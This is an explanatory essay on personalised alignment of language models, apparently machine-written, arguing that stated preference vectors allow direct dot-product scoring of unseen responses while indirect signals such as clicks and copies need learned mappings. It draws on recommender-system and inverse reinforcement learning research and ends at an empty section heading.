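# Why implicit preferences need learned mappings and explicit preferences can be scored directly

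## Stated preferences, ratings and indirect signals

Personalised alignment is research on fitting a language model's behaviour to the individual user, whereas most alignment work fits it to people in general. A language model is a program that writes a response to a prompt, such as a question or an instruction. Several quite different responses to the same prompt can all be correct. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train these models, imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt response would tell the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warm response would offer sympathy before suggesting one quick run-through and a rest. Both are reasonable, and which is better depends on the user.

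Lambert describes three steps for getting a model to write responses that people like. Developers first train a model to follow users' questions. They then collect human judgements, most often choices between two responses to the same prompt, and use them to build a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number meant to reflect how much people like the response. Finally, in the reinforcement learning step, they have the first model write many responses, score each with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers use a reward model mostly because people cannot judge every response written during training, so a model fitted to a limited number of their comparisons stands in for them. Lambert warns that the score is at best a proxy for what people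 want, and that training too hard towards it gives bad results.

An ordinary reward model does not take the user as an input. Developers pool comparisons from many people and fit one score for everybody. The standard procedure treats disagreement between people as noise, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) gives this as its reason for studying personalised alignment. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the pooled preference as an average of individual preferences over all users. They illustrate the problem with a question about gene editing. User A wants clinical data, technical terms and a detailed account of the risks, while User B would rather hear that gene editing is like a smart eraser for mistakes in a recipe. The generic answer, that the research is promising but needs more caution, is not much use to either. Evidence is mixed on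 whether personalised methods outperform pooled ones. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* cites studies that found an advantage and another that found non-personalised baselines were often as good or better.

A personalised system uses what it knows about a user for one of two objectives, which are to produce a reward or to produce a response. A reward is a number that scores a finished response for a given user and prompt. It can also help produce the response, if developers train the model towards it or use it to guide the choice of words during writing. But a system can personalise its responses without a reward, most simply by adding the user's history to the prompt. Guan and colleagues list other methods, including compressing the history into a numerical code that the model reads and changing some of the model's parameters for each user. Such systems may never compute how much the user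 would like a given response, and the only visible result is the text the model writes.

### The claim and its terms

In the same survey, Guan and colleagues make the claim at issue, that a system with explicit preferences can directly compute a user's judgement of an unseen response, one for which the user has given no signal. By contrast, they write, "implicit preferences require data-driven learning to map indirect signals to personalization objectives". They make the claim in one sentence of a passage about what a system should remember about its users, and offer no proof or experiment to support it. The claim depends almost entirely on the definitions just before it, which are narrower than the everyday meanings of "explicit" and "implicit".

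An explicit preference here is a user's stated stance on a named quality of responses, called a preference dimension. A number from −1 to 1 represents the stance. Positive values mean liking, negative values mean disliking, and zero means indifference, while the size of the number shows the strength. For example, a request for more technical detail might become 0.8 on a technical-detail dimension. A user's stances together form the preference vector. The rating vector describes the response on the same dimensions, such as how technical, long or warm it is. Direct scoring multiplies the two vectors dimension by dimension and adds up the products. This sum doesn't depend on the user having seen the response before, so it works for unseen responses.

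Implicit preferences are indirect signals that only vaguely reflect how a user would judge a particular response. Guan and colleagues name three sources:

- User-generated content is text the person has written, such as posts, reviews and chat records, from which a system might estimate expertise, interests or style.
- Demographic attributes are facts people report about themselves, for example age, gender and education.
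- Behavioural signals are patterns of interaction, and here the survey puts clicks together with ratings and choices between responses.

In *Personalization of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) define user documents, user attributes and user interactions in much the same way.

None of these signals includes an explicit stance. A system that has only a log of clicks has no preference vector to multiply, so it needs a function that turns clicks into scores or text. If the claim is right, someone has to fit this function, called a learned mapping, to data, because many different tastes could have produced the same clicks.

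The survey's worked example combines these kinds of evidence and shows how blurred the line between them is. An imaginary user with an MBA and five years in consulting asks about quantum computing, complains that the answer is too theoretical and asks for uses in business or daily life. In two later exchanges, about a trip to Japan and about public speaking, the user picks the practical response over the encyclopaedic one. The system concludes that the user strongly prefers practical explanations. When the user then asks about blockchain, it should favour a response that compares a blockchain to a shared notebook over one about cryptographic hashing. Guan and colleagues treat all of this evidence as implicit. Yet the user's complaint includes the remark that theory without application is not helpful, and the profile, under demographic attributes, records a preference for case studies over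 theoretical frameworks. Both plainly state a view on a named quality, though neither has a number or a place on a fixed list of dimensions. Some "implicit" evidence is therefore much closer to being directly scorable than a click is, and if a test of the claim groups the two together, its results will be hard to interpret.

The system's conclusion in this example is a case of preference inference, which estimates the user's explicit preferences from indirect signals before using them. Guan and colleagues recommend it because explicit preferences are precise but scarce, while implicit signals are plentiful but noisy and inconsistent. Explicit preferences are scarce because people are often unwilling to state what they want, cannot put it into words, or do not know. The procedure has three steps: choose the dimensions, estimate the user's stances from each example, and combine the estimates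 where they conflict. They say a plain average is enough for the last step if the stances do not change with the context or with the response's other qualities. Inference still needs a mapping from indirect evidence to stances, but applies it earlier, in the second step, and any errors there carry through into an otherwise exact sum. *POPI* (2025) describes a variant without a vector, in which one language model turns raw user signals into a written summary of preferences and another writes the response with the summary in its prompt.

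### Three things called a rating

Guan and colleagues class ratings with clicks as implicit signals, but in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, a star rating is the standard case of *explicit* feedback. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018), in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, define explicit feedback as a user's deliberate, unambiguous assessment of quality, and count stars, likes and thumbs as examples. Implicit feedback covers actions that people take for other reasons, such as playing a track or lingering on a page.

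Jannach and colleagues classify feedback by whether the user meant to give an opinion, while Guan and colleagues classify preferences by whether the user named the quality the opinion was about. A thumbs-up is therefore explicit under the first definition and implicit under the second. The confusion can be traced to one of the works Guan and colleagues cite for their distinction, *Modeling User Preferences in Recommender Systems* (2014), which classifies explicit and implicit *feedback*. Other writers on language models have kept the sense used in recommender research. Zhang and colleagues call a choice between two responses explicit feedback, and *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a preprint survey, separates deliberate human annotations from behavioural signals in the same way.

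Direct scoring requires knowing which qualities a user wants in an answer. Suppose a user gives five stars to an answer about gene editing. The rating shows that the answer pleased the user, but not whether the reason was its detail, length or tone, so the system has no specific preferences to score the next answer against.

The ratings used in direct scoring differ from both stated preferences and indirect signals because they describe the item, not the user. Guan and colleagues call the rating vector user-agnostic, since an answer can score high on technical detail whether or not its reader likes detail. Multi-criteria ratings, which Jannach and colleagues also describe, are easy to mistake for stated preferences. A guest who gives a hotel five for location and two for quiet has deliberately rated specific qualities of the hotel, but the ratings don't show how much the guest cares about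 quiet.

The table follows one imaginary user, a biologist who likes technical detail, and one answer about gene editing.

| What the system has | In recommender research | For Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Her settings contain the line "more technical detail" | an indirect signal about any one answer | explicit preference |
| She gives the answer five stars | explicit feedback | implicit (behavioural signal) |
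| She copies a paragraph of the answer | implicit feedback | implicit (behavioural signal) |
| Her earlier questions are full of technical terms | implicit feedback, since writing counts as behaviour | implicit (user-generated content) |
| Her profile gives her profession | usually not feedback at all | implicit (demographic attribute) |
| The answer scores 0.9 for technical detail, whoever reads it | information about the item, not feedback | one entry in the rating vector |

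The middle cell of the first row rests on an analogy. Jannach and colleagues treat a "like" for an artist as indirect evidence about that artist's songs, because the listener has not judged any particular song. Guan and colleagues, by contrast, call a preference explicit when it expresses a stance on an attribute. The two groups therefore use opposite labels in the first two rows.

Neither side applies its own distinction perfectly. Jannach and colleagues say that explicit and implicit feedback form a continuum, and that a person may give a film four stars as a private reminder, not to inform the system. In their overview of training datasets, Guan and colleagues label the human ratings in SHP, which concerns helpfulness, "explicit preference" and those in PRISM "behavioral signals". The difference could be principled, since PRISM has no defined dimensions. But HelpSteer, which has scores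 on five named dimensions from helpfulness to verbosity, is also listed under behavioral signals, and it is hard to see what rule would produce all three labels.

*Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) uses "implicit preference" in yet another sense, for the unstated goals and risk tolerance that a system should infer from the evidence. Calling the evidence itself an "implicit preference signal" helps avoid confusing the two.

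### Votes and behaviour in early recommender systems

The distinction between explicit and implicit preferences goes back at least to the 1990s. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, compared methods of predicting what a person will like from other people's recorded preferences, which they called votes. A user casts an explicit vote consciously, usually on a numerical scale. In GroupLens, their example, users rated articles in online discussion groups from one (bad) to five (good) after reading them. The researcher infers an implicit vote from behaviour. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie recorded a 1 for each area of Microsoft's website that a person had visited. They also used two weeks of television viewing data from the summer of 1996, recording each programme as watched or not.

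The researchers stipulated that a visit counted as a positive vote rather than learning that translation from data. This bears on the word "require" in the claim, since a mapping from behaviour to preference can also come from a written rule. The rule may be a bad one, because people do visit pages they end up disliking, and checking it requires an independent record of what people liked.

The next step, predicting votes on titles the user had not yet seen, relied on learning from other people's data. One family of methods started from the user's own average vote and adjusted it by how far other users' votes on the title departed from *their* averages, with more weight on users whose past votes were similar. Breese and colleagues needed such methods for explicit votes just as much as for implicit ones, because a person's five stars for one film do not, by themselves, yield a score for another.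 A vote was explicit in the old sense if the user gave it deliberately, but that did not make unseen items directly scorable. This is a fair argument for drawing the line where Guan and colleagues draw it.

In the same year, Oard and Kim asked in *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (1998) whether behaviour could replace explicit ratings altogether, since rating takes effort and many users will not bother. They sorted the useful behaviour into examination (selecting an item, spending time on it, buying it), retention (saving or printing it) and reference (forwarding or quoting it). They also described two ways a system could use this behaviour. It could first estimate the rating a user would have given and then predict ratings for new items, or it could first predict how the user will behave towards a new item and then infer the item's value from that behaviour. The first approach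 is a forerunner of preference inference, but it produces only one overall rating, without the reasons for it. For the second, they knew of only a simplified precedent, a 1993 program that predicted how long someone would spend on a new article and assumed that longer meant better, which is another stipulated rule.

Three years later, in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (2001), the same two researchers added a fourth category, annotation, and included explicit ratings in it as another kind of observable behaviour. They presented this as a way to unify implicit and explicit feedback in one framework. Guan and colleagues' treatment of ratings as behaviour therefore has a precedent in recommender research.

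Different kinds of evidence can test different parts of the claim. Theory can establish whether a given signal, even in unlimited quantity, is enough to determine a user's score for an unseen response. In simulations, researchers set the true preference and can measure how far an estimate falls from it, but the results apply only to users who behave like the simulated ones. Experiments with language models and with people can compare stated and inferred preferences on the same task. Field data from deployed systems can show which mappings companies learn from behaviour and what users then do, but usually include no separate record of what those users wanted.

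## Scoring a new response from stated preferences

Guan and colleagues write the sum behind direct scoring as a dot product. Let p be the user's preference vector and r the rating vector of a response y in a context c, meaning the prompt and any conversation before it. With n preference dimensions, the user's score for the response is

score(y, c) = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

The same stances apply to every response. Suppose a user has stances on technical detail, length and humour, and a model has written a long answer and a short one:

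| | Technical detail | Length | Humour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's stance | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Long answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.72 − 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.39 |
| Short answer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 − 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.47 |

The short answer scores higher, although the user cares most about technical detail and the long answer has nearly twice as much of it. The margin is small. If the user had put the dislike of length at −0.3 instead of −0.5, the long answer would have scored higher, 0.53 to 0.49, so the ranking depends heavily on whether people can state their stances that precisely.

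Neither list contains the user's reaction to the answer, so the system can score an answer before anyone reads it.

Most technical work on the problem uses a more restricted vector. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) describes the standard set-up, which has one reward model for each objective and user weights that are zero or positive and sum to one. Such weights can express importance but not dislike. The user's vector above is easy to convert by replacing length with brevity (one minus length) and then dividing the weights by their total. This gives about 0.53 for technical detail, 0.33 for brevity and 0.13 for humour, and the short answer still scores highest. The conversion loses the overall strength of the user's preferences, but this doesn't affect which response comes first.

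### From a score to a response

A score can only rank existing text, so the simplest way to get high-scoring text is to write several candidates and keep the best. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) does this piece by piece as it builds a response. A drafting model proposes seven possible next steps, and three scorers, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rate each one. Each scorer is the main model plus a small set of extra parameters fitted to one quality, and its rating measures how much more probable the candidate is with those parameters than without them. The system puts the three sets of ratings on a common scale, multiplies them by the user's weights and adds them up. It then compares the candidates in pairs, discounting uncertain ratings, and uses the results to choose the next step.

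The system compares candidates in pairs because picking the highest score is unreliable when scores are close. Karmakar and colleagues prove that errors of just over half the gap between the top two candidates, or 0.04 on each score in the example above, can reverse the choice. When their comparison rule is combined with a weighted random choice, the selection shifts only gradually as the errors grow. In their tests, the system reached 0.797 on a combined measure of the three qualities, against 0.750 for the best of five other methods that also work during writing. New weights took effect in 0.05 milliseconds with no retraining. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly reports that changing the scorer moved responses in a predictable direction when candidates were chosen at sentence and paragraph breaks.

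The drawback is that finding a good response can take many candidates. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts to target levels of reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length, and measured how far each result was from its target. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, could produce good rewrites but rarely did. The best of four attempts by this model had a lower median error (0.404) than single attempts by any model in the study, including GPT-4.1 (0.429), but each further doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031.

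Training on the weighted reward avoids this cost when the user is waiting, because developers pay it in advance. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights and write it at the top of a prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."
2. Have the model write a response.
3. Score the response with a separate reward model for each objective.
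4. Multiply the scores by the weights and add them up.
5. Adjust the model to make responses with a high total more likely, and start again with new weights.

Lee and colleagues changed the first step, in which earlier methods drew the weights from a fixed distribution, by continually shifting the draw towards weightings on which the model currently does worst. After training, anyone can change the balance by editing the prompt. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model gave a plain list with all the weight on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws at an even split, and refused to answer with all the weight on harmlessness. Training took about 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours for eleven separate models, each trained for one weighting. The base model was Llama 2 7B, which dates from 2023, so the comparison between methods is more informative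 than the absolute quality.

Developers can also train on comparisons instead of scoring fresh responses. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) studies one such method, called MODPO. It starts from pairs of responses in which one is more helpful, and a trained scorer measures how the two differ on a second quality. Training pushes the model towards the more helpful response, more strongly if that response is also better on the second quality and more weakly if it is worse. Developers can represent a negative stance by reversing the sign of the second quality's term, for example to train for short responses instead of long ones. When Tsoi and Dönmez did this, low weights on helpfulness gave concise responses and high weights gave helpful ones.

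A third approach is to train one model for each objective and combine the models once a user gives their weights. Rewarded Soups, which Lee and colleagues use for comparison, takes a weighted average of the models' parameters. For a user who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% humour, the system multiplies each parameter of the helpful model by 0.7 and the matching parameter of the humorous model by 0.3, adds the two, and writes the response with the resulting model. Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) keeps the models separate. To choose each token (a word or word fragment), the system runs every model and mixes their probabilities for the next token in the user's proportions.

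Both kinds of mixing depend on a blend of models behaving like a model trained for that blend of preferences. Tsoi and Dönmez tested a version of this with MODPO models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a weighting they had not yet trained, they either used the nearest trained model or averaged the parameters of the two neighbouring models, then compared the result with a model trained for exactly that weighting. Averaging came closer overall, with a mean gap of 1.14 on the scorers' scales against 1.69 for the nearest model. But it did badly when helpfulness had a weight of 0.9, and they trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

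Even when a preference is stated perfectly, the response may not fit it. When Chang and colleagues asked models to change some qualities of a text, the models changed others as well. On a scale from 0 (no unrequested change) to 1 (only unrequested change), the median for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.718, and no model did better in a single attempt. Requests for harder text usually made the text more formal too. Llama's error was 0.404 on requests that fit this pattern and 0.535 on requests for harder but less formal text. Reinforcement learning cut a smaller model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119 in a simplified test with two qualities, but the side effects remained. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

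### Where learning remains

Adding up the products takes no training, but getting the ratings usually does. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual approach of fitting a reward model for each objective to comparisons on that objective alone. The 0.9 for technical detail is therefore usually the output of a learned mapping, but this mapping goes from text to a rating of one quality, not from a user's behaviour to a preference. Developers can fit it once, on other people's judgements, and use it for everybody, so direct scoring still relies on training, but not on training for each user.

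That second kind of learning can go wrong. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses for qualities including truthfulness, but the scorer rated the trained models less truthful than the models they started from. The trained models also wrote repetitive answers of up to about 970 words. When the researchers blocked the repetition, the answers shrank by 59% and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Tsoi and Dönmez could not establish whether the scorer penalises repetition or the answers had improved. If the scorer does penalise repetition, a user who asks for truthfulness gets responses scored partly on a preference they never stated.

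Lee and colleagues checked for the same sort of problem by rescoring finished responses with reward models not used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, but scores fell sharply for Rewards-in-Context, a rival method that writes target scores into the prompt. They suspect that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the reward models used in training rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure.

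Some scorers need no training. Chang and colleagues measured length by counting words, reading difficulty with a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and formality from the mix of parts of speech. They chose fixed rules so that they could attribute errors to the language model rather than the scorer. A preference about length can therefore be scored directly from the text, but it is hard to think of a similar rule for warmth or truthfulness.

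A developer must also convert the user's words into a vector, either by choosing a convention or by training a model, since "more technical detail" doesn't specify a number such as 0.8. Chang and colleagues used a convention for the reverse conversion, from numbers to requests, in which "slightly" meant a change below 0.2 and "much" meant a change above 0.5. They expected this alone to cause some error, because a model may understand "slightly" differently.

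A more serious complication is that a model must learn to follow stated preferences when the personalisation objective is a response instead of a reward. Lee and colleagues put the same percentages into prompts for the untrained base model, and its responses barely changed. The trained model covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives that it had not trained on. The weights used in training came from a probability distribution, not from people, and a new user needs to supply only the weights. The contrast that Guan and colleagues draw is therefore clearest for rewards. For responses, both kinds of preference go through a learned mapping, but developers can fit the mapping for explicit preferences without any data about users.

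All these methods assume the vector is known. *Spectral Souping* (2026) points out that a system usually does not know it before interacting with the user, and estimating it from the user's choices is a separate problem.

### Assumptions behind the sum

The dot product gives the right score only if the list of dimensions covers everything the user cares about, since leaving out a quality has the same effect as giving it a stance of zero. Without a formality dimension, for example, the score would not reflect that a harder text had also become stiff. Users who don't mention a quality might not care whether it changes, or they might want it left alone. A stance of zero in the dot product represents the first case, but Chang and colleagues assumed the second and counted any change in an unmentioned quality as an error.

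Direct scoring also assumes that a response's ratings are the same for every user. This is reasonable for length but doubtful for humour, because people who ask for humour want jokes that they find funny themselves. A scorer fitted to other people's judgements may give 0.6 for humour to an answer that this user finds tiresome. To rate humour for this user, the system would have to learn what they find funny, and direct scoring was supposed to make that kind of learning unnecessary.

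Scorers need **comparable scales**. If the technical-detail scorer in the example marked out of ten, the long answer would win by 6.87 to 4.07, with no change in the user or the answers. Karmakar and colleagues point out that nothing in the training of separate scorers fixes their scales, and prove that a scorer's influence on the ranking is its weight multiplied by the spread of its ratings. An objective with widely spread ratings can therefore dominate one that the user cares about more. They correct this by subtracting each scorer's average over the current candidates and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that the weights alone determine each scorer's influence.

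But this remedy changes what the weights mean. With only the two answers from the example as candidates, every rating becomes +1 or −1, so a gap of 0.4 in technical detail counts as much as a gap of 0.6 in length. The long answer now scores higher, 0.1 to −0.1. The score also depends on which other candidates are present, and a response on its own has no meaningful score. Neither ranking of the two answers is correct until someone decides what a stance of 0.8 is relative to, and users probably haven't thought about that.

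Adding up the effects means that enough of one quality can always make up for a lack of another. Consider three responses rated for detail and warmth: one scores 1 and 0, another 0 and 1, and a third 0.45 on both. Someone who wants a bit of each might well like the third best, but no set of positive weights can put it first. If the weights sum to one, the larger is at least 0.5, so one of the first two responses always scores at least 0.5, while the third scores 0.45. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) holds that conflicting objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness have "no natural scalarization", meaning no obvious way to combine them into a single number. It proposes maximising one objective while keeping the others above set minimums. A user can state a minimum as easily as a weight, and a system with suitable scorers can check it just as directly, so the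 objection applies to adding up the effects, not to scoring from stated preferences in general.

Overlapping dimensions cause double counting. In HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favour different responses in only 2.7% of the pairs that Tsoi and Dönmez used, and the two scores for their starting model's answers had a correlation of 0.98. A user who gives 0.5 to each has in effect given almost 1 to a single quality. Guan and colleagues suggest building independent dimensions out of the original ones when needed, for instance with principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated mixtures of variables. This may make the dimensions easier to work with, but it does not solve the double counting by itself, because every response keeps the same score if the system converts the user's stances exactly along with the dimensions.

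The sum also can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of a quality. With a stance of 0.8 on technical detail, more detail always raises the score, whereas Chang and colleagues gave each quality a target level and penalised overshooting it. Guan and colleagues reply to such objections that a linear sum can capture complex preferences if one first transforms the dimensions, and this is mathematically correct. For example, let d be the rating for detail, and add d² as a second dimension. With a stance of 0.6 on d and −0.5 on d², the total is 0.6d − 0.5d², which is highest when d is 0.6 and falls on either side. The user only has to name the preferred level, and a fixed rule can work out the two stances.

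The same approach works when a stance depends on another dimension's rating, which Guan and colleagues allow. Suppose the user in the example minds length less when an answer is detailed, so the stance on length changes from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.6d, where d is the detail rating. Multiplying this by the length rating gives the old term plus 0.6 times the product of detail and length. Treating the product as a new dimension with a fixed stance of 0.6 makes the sum linear again. The long answer now scores higher, about 0.77 to 0.50. Guan and colleagues also allow stances to vary with context. A user might want technical detail about gene editing but none about a trip to Japan, which could be handled by using a separate detail dimension for each setting.

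AlignX, a training dataset that Guan and colleagues list, has 90 dimensions, which makes 4,005 possible products of two dimensions, before counting contexts. If a user states the exceptions that matter ("detail only when it's for work"), the system can still compute the score directly. But nobody will state thousands of stances, and most people probably could not say how their dislike of length changes with the level of detail. Guan and colleagues accept in their discussion of preference inference that once stances vary with the context or the ratings, a system needs data to learn how they vary. The same holds for a user who has stated a preference vector. The stated preferences fix part of the scoring function, and the system has to learn the rest from how the user, or people like them, responded to earlier answers.

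## Why an indirect signal does not determine a reward

What a user did with an earlier answer is not always a good guide to how much they liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the gap with a small model of copying:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the response and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is disposed to copy a response they like, and 0 if they would leave it uncopied anyway. Y is 1 if the user copies the response, and it is the only one of the three that a system can log. A copy means that both hidden values are 1, but a missing copy has three possible explanations:

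| Likes it (Y*) | Disposed to copy (T) | Copy (Y) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | pastes a useful answer into a document |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | enjoys a chat and moves on |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wanted something to paste, but the answer was no use |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | dislikes the chat and would not have copied it anyway |

### Liking and acting

Wang and colleagues observe that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy conversational replies, however much they like them. Suppose 50% of readers like a factual answer, and 80% of those readers copy it. Suppose also that 90% like a conversational reply, and 10% of those readers copy it. Then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of readers copy the answer, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% copy the reply. A reward model fitted to copies would score the factual answer much higher, although more readers liked the reply.

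Treating every missing copy as a dislike adds errors, and the error rate differs between responses. Of 100 readers of the conversational reply, 91 don't copy it, and 81 of those liked it (89%). Of 100 readers of the factual answer, 60 don't copy it, and only 10 of those liked it (17%). Standard methods for data with only positive examples often assume that this percentage is the same for every response, which is why Wang and colleagues reject them.

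Collecting more copy data does not reveal how many readers liked a response. If 20% of readers copy it, perhaps 80% liked it and a quarter of those copied it (0.8 × 0.25), or perhaps 25% liked it and 80% of those copied it (0.25 × 0.8). Data from another million readers would make the 20% estimate more precise but would fit both explanations equally well. At least 20% of readers must have liked the response, since nobody in this model copies a response they dislike. To learn more than this minimum, a developer has to add an assumption, such as that people who like two answers to the same kind of question are equally likely to copy either. Under that assumption, the answer with the higher copy rate is also the one more people liked, but copy data alone cannot confirm the assumption. Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates liking and acting separately, and their proof that its training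 objective is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four cases are already correct.

Some signals do not reliably show even that a person liked an item. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. People can click on an article before judging it, whereas they usually copy text after reading it.

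Even a perfect estimate of liking would apply only to the response that the user saw. Like a five-star rating, it would not show which qualities the user liked, so it could not by itself score a new answer. Personalisation also leaves much less data for each response, because a copy rate needs many readers and a single user either copies the response or doesn't. The system therefore has to pool this user's reactions to similar responses, or the reactions of similar users, and the results depend on what the developer counts as similar.

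### One behaviour, many rewards

The same problem arises more generally in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would explain it. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the candidates, they suggested preferring a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the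 researchers added it themselves rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity about the reward is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each leaves the order of preferences unchanged. If the person acts optimally, observing more of their choices can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. For example, a user who always picks the shorter of two answers might like brevity or dislike jargon, and offering her some short answers full of jargon would help to show which.

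But people make mistakes, often systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person by a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and reasoning errors. They prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. In the example, the user may like short answers and choose well, hate short answers and reliably choose what she hates, or not care and pick short answers out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices in every possible test.

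Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations doesn't rule out the sillier ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so "hates short answers and chooses badly" is about as simple as "likes short answers and chooses well". Some useless explanations are simpler than the sensible one. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account has to describe the person's goals and biases separately. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, and Armstrong and Mindermann present parts of the argument as semi-formal.

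They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that observation alone cannot establish. People seem to share some of these already, since they often agree on when somebody is being irrational. The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose better options more often and otherwise make random errors. This rules out the explanation that a user reliably chooses what she hates, but few people would take that explanation seriously, so the theorem matters more in practice for ordinary biases. Maghakian and colleagues give the example of clickbait headlines, which exploit curiosity to get clicks for poor articles. Given enough of those clicks, a system that treats errors as random will infer that readers like the articles.

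### Learning what feedback means

In interaction-grounded learning, a system tries to learn from feedback without being told what the feedback means. Xie, Langford and colleagues introduced it in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) and give the example of a smart speaker that has to learn how its owner expresses pleasure or annoyance. In each round, the system sees a context x, such as the user and the situation, takes an action a, such as showing a response, and observes feedback y. A hidden reward r is 1 if the action succeeded and 0 if not. The system never observes r, but its goal is to choose actions that make r high.

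A system cannot determine a reward from an indirect signal without further assumptions. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, consider feedback that only repeats who the user was and what the system showed. This gives the learner no new information, so any method that succeeds in one world must fail in another where the records are the same but the rewards differ. Even with richer feedback, every world has a mirror image in which the user's likes and dislikes are swapped and every reaction has the opposite meaning. Both worlds produce the same feedback, so the system needs a further assumption or other information to determine which one it is in.

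The 2021 method gets this information from knowing that random actions do badly. It searches for a policy and a decoder together, where the decoder turns feedback into an estimated reward. The search maximises the difference between the policy's decoded reward and the decoded reward of random actions. Xie and colleagues show that this difference equals

(V − V₀) × Δ

where V is the policy's average true reward, V₀ is the same for random actions, and Δ is how much higher the decoder scores feedback from successes than feedback from failures. Suppose that one action in ten is right in each situation, so that V₀ is 0.1. The best policy with a correct decoder gets (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. The worst policy with a decoder that reads everything backwards gets (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the search settles on the correct pair. With only two actions, random choice is right half the time, both pairs get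 0.5, and the method cannot tell them apart.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The system guessed the digit and received another image as feedback, a one if the guess was right and a zero if it was wrong. It was not told which image meant a right guess. After 60,000 examples it identified 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a system that was told whether each guess was right and 91% for one that saw the correct answers.

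They also showed that the feedback alone is not enough to determine the reward. In one of ten imaginary versions of the task, a right guess produces an image of a three, and a wrong guess produces any other digit at random. Each of the other versions uses a different digit for a right guess. If the system guesses at random, it is right a tenth of the time, so each digit makes up a tenth of the feedback in all ten versions. A method that only sorts the feedback into groups therefore cannot find out which digit means success, even with unlimited data. Interaction-grounded learning can, because it also uses the link between the feedback and what the system did in each situation.

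All versions of the approach restrict what the feedback can depend on:

| Version | Feedback depends on | In a recommender or chat system |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | satisfaction only | everyone shows pleasure in the same way, whatever they have just seen |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | satisfaction and the item shown | reactions may differ between items, but all users react alike |
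| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022 | satisfaction and the user | each user has their own way of reacting and uses it for every item |

The 2022 extension covers feedback that depends on the action. This suits brain signals, which reflect both a person's perception of the system's output and their judgment of it. The method splits the feedback for each action into two groups. It then needs a baseline policy for that action, already known to do well or badly, to determine which group indicates success.

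Personalisation requires a version that lets users differ, and only the one by Maghakian and colleagues does. Copying fits its assumption if people copy because they asked a factual question, since the context can include the prompt. The assumption fails if they copy one answer because it contains a neat table but don't copy an equally welcome answer to the same prompt, because the response itself then affects the feedback. Maghakian and colleagues accept that feedback often depends on content as well as on the user, and say that the problem is intractable if it can depend on both in arbitrary ways.

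### Guessing the response from the reaction

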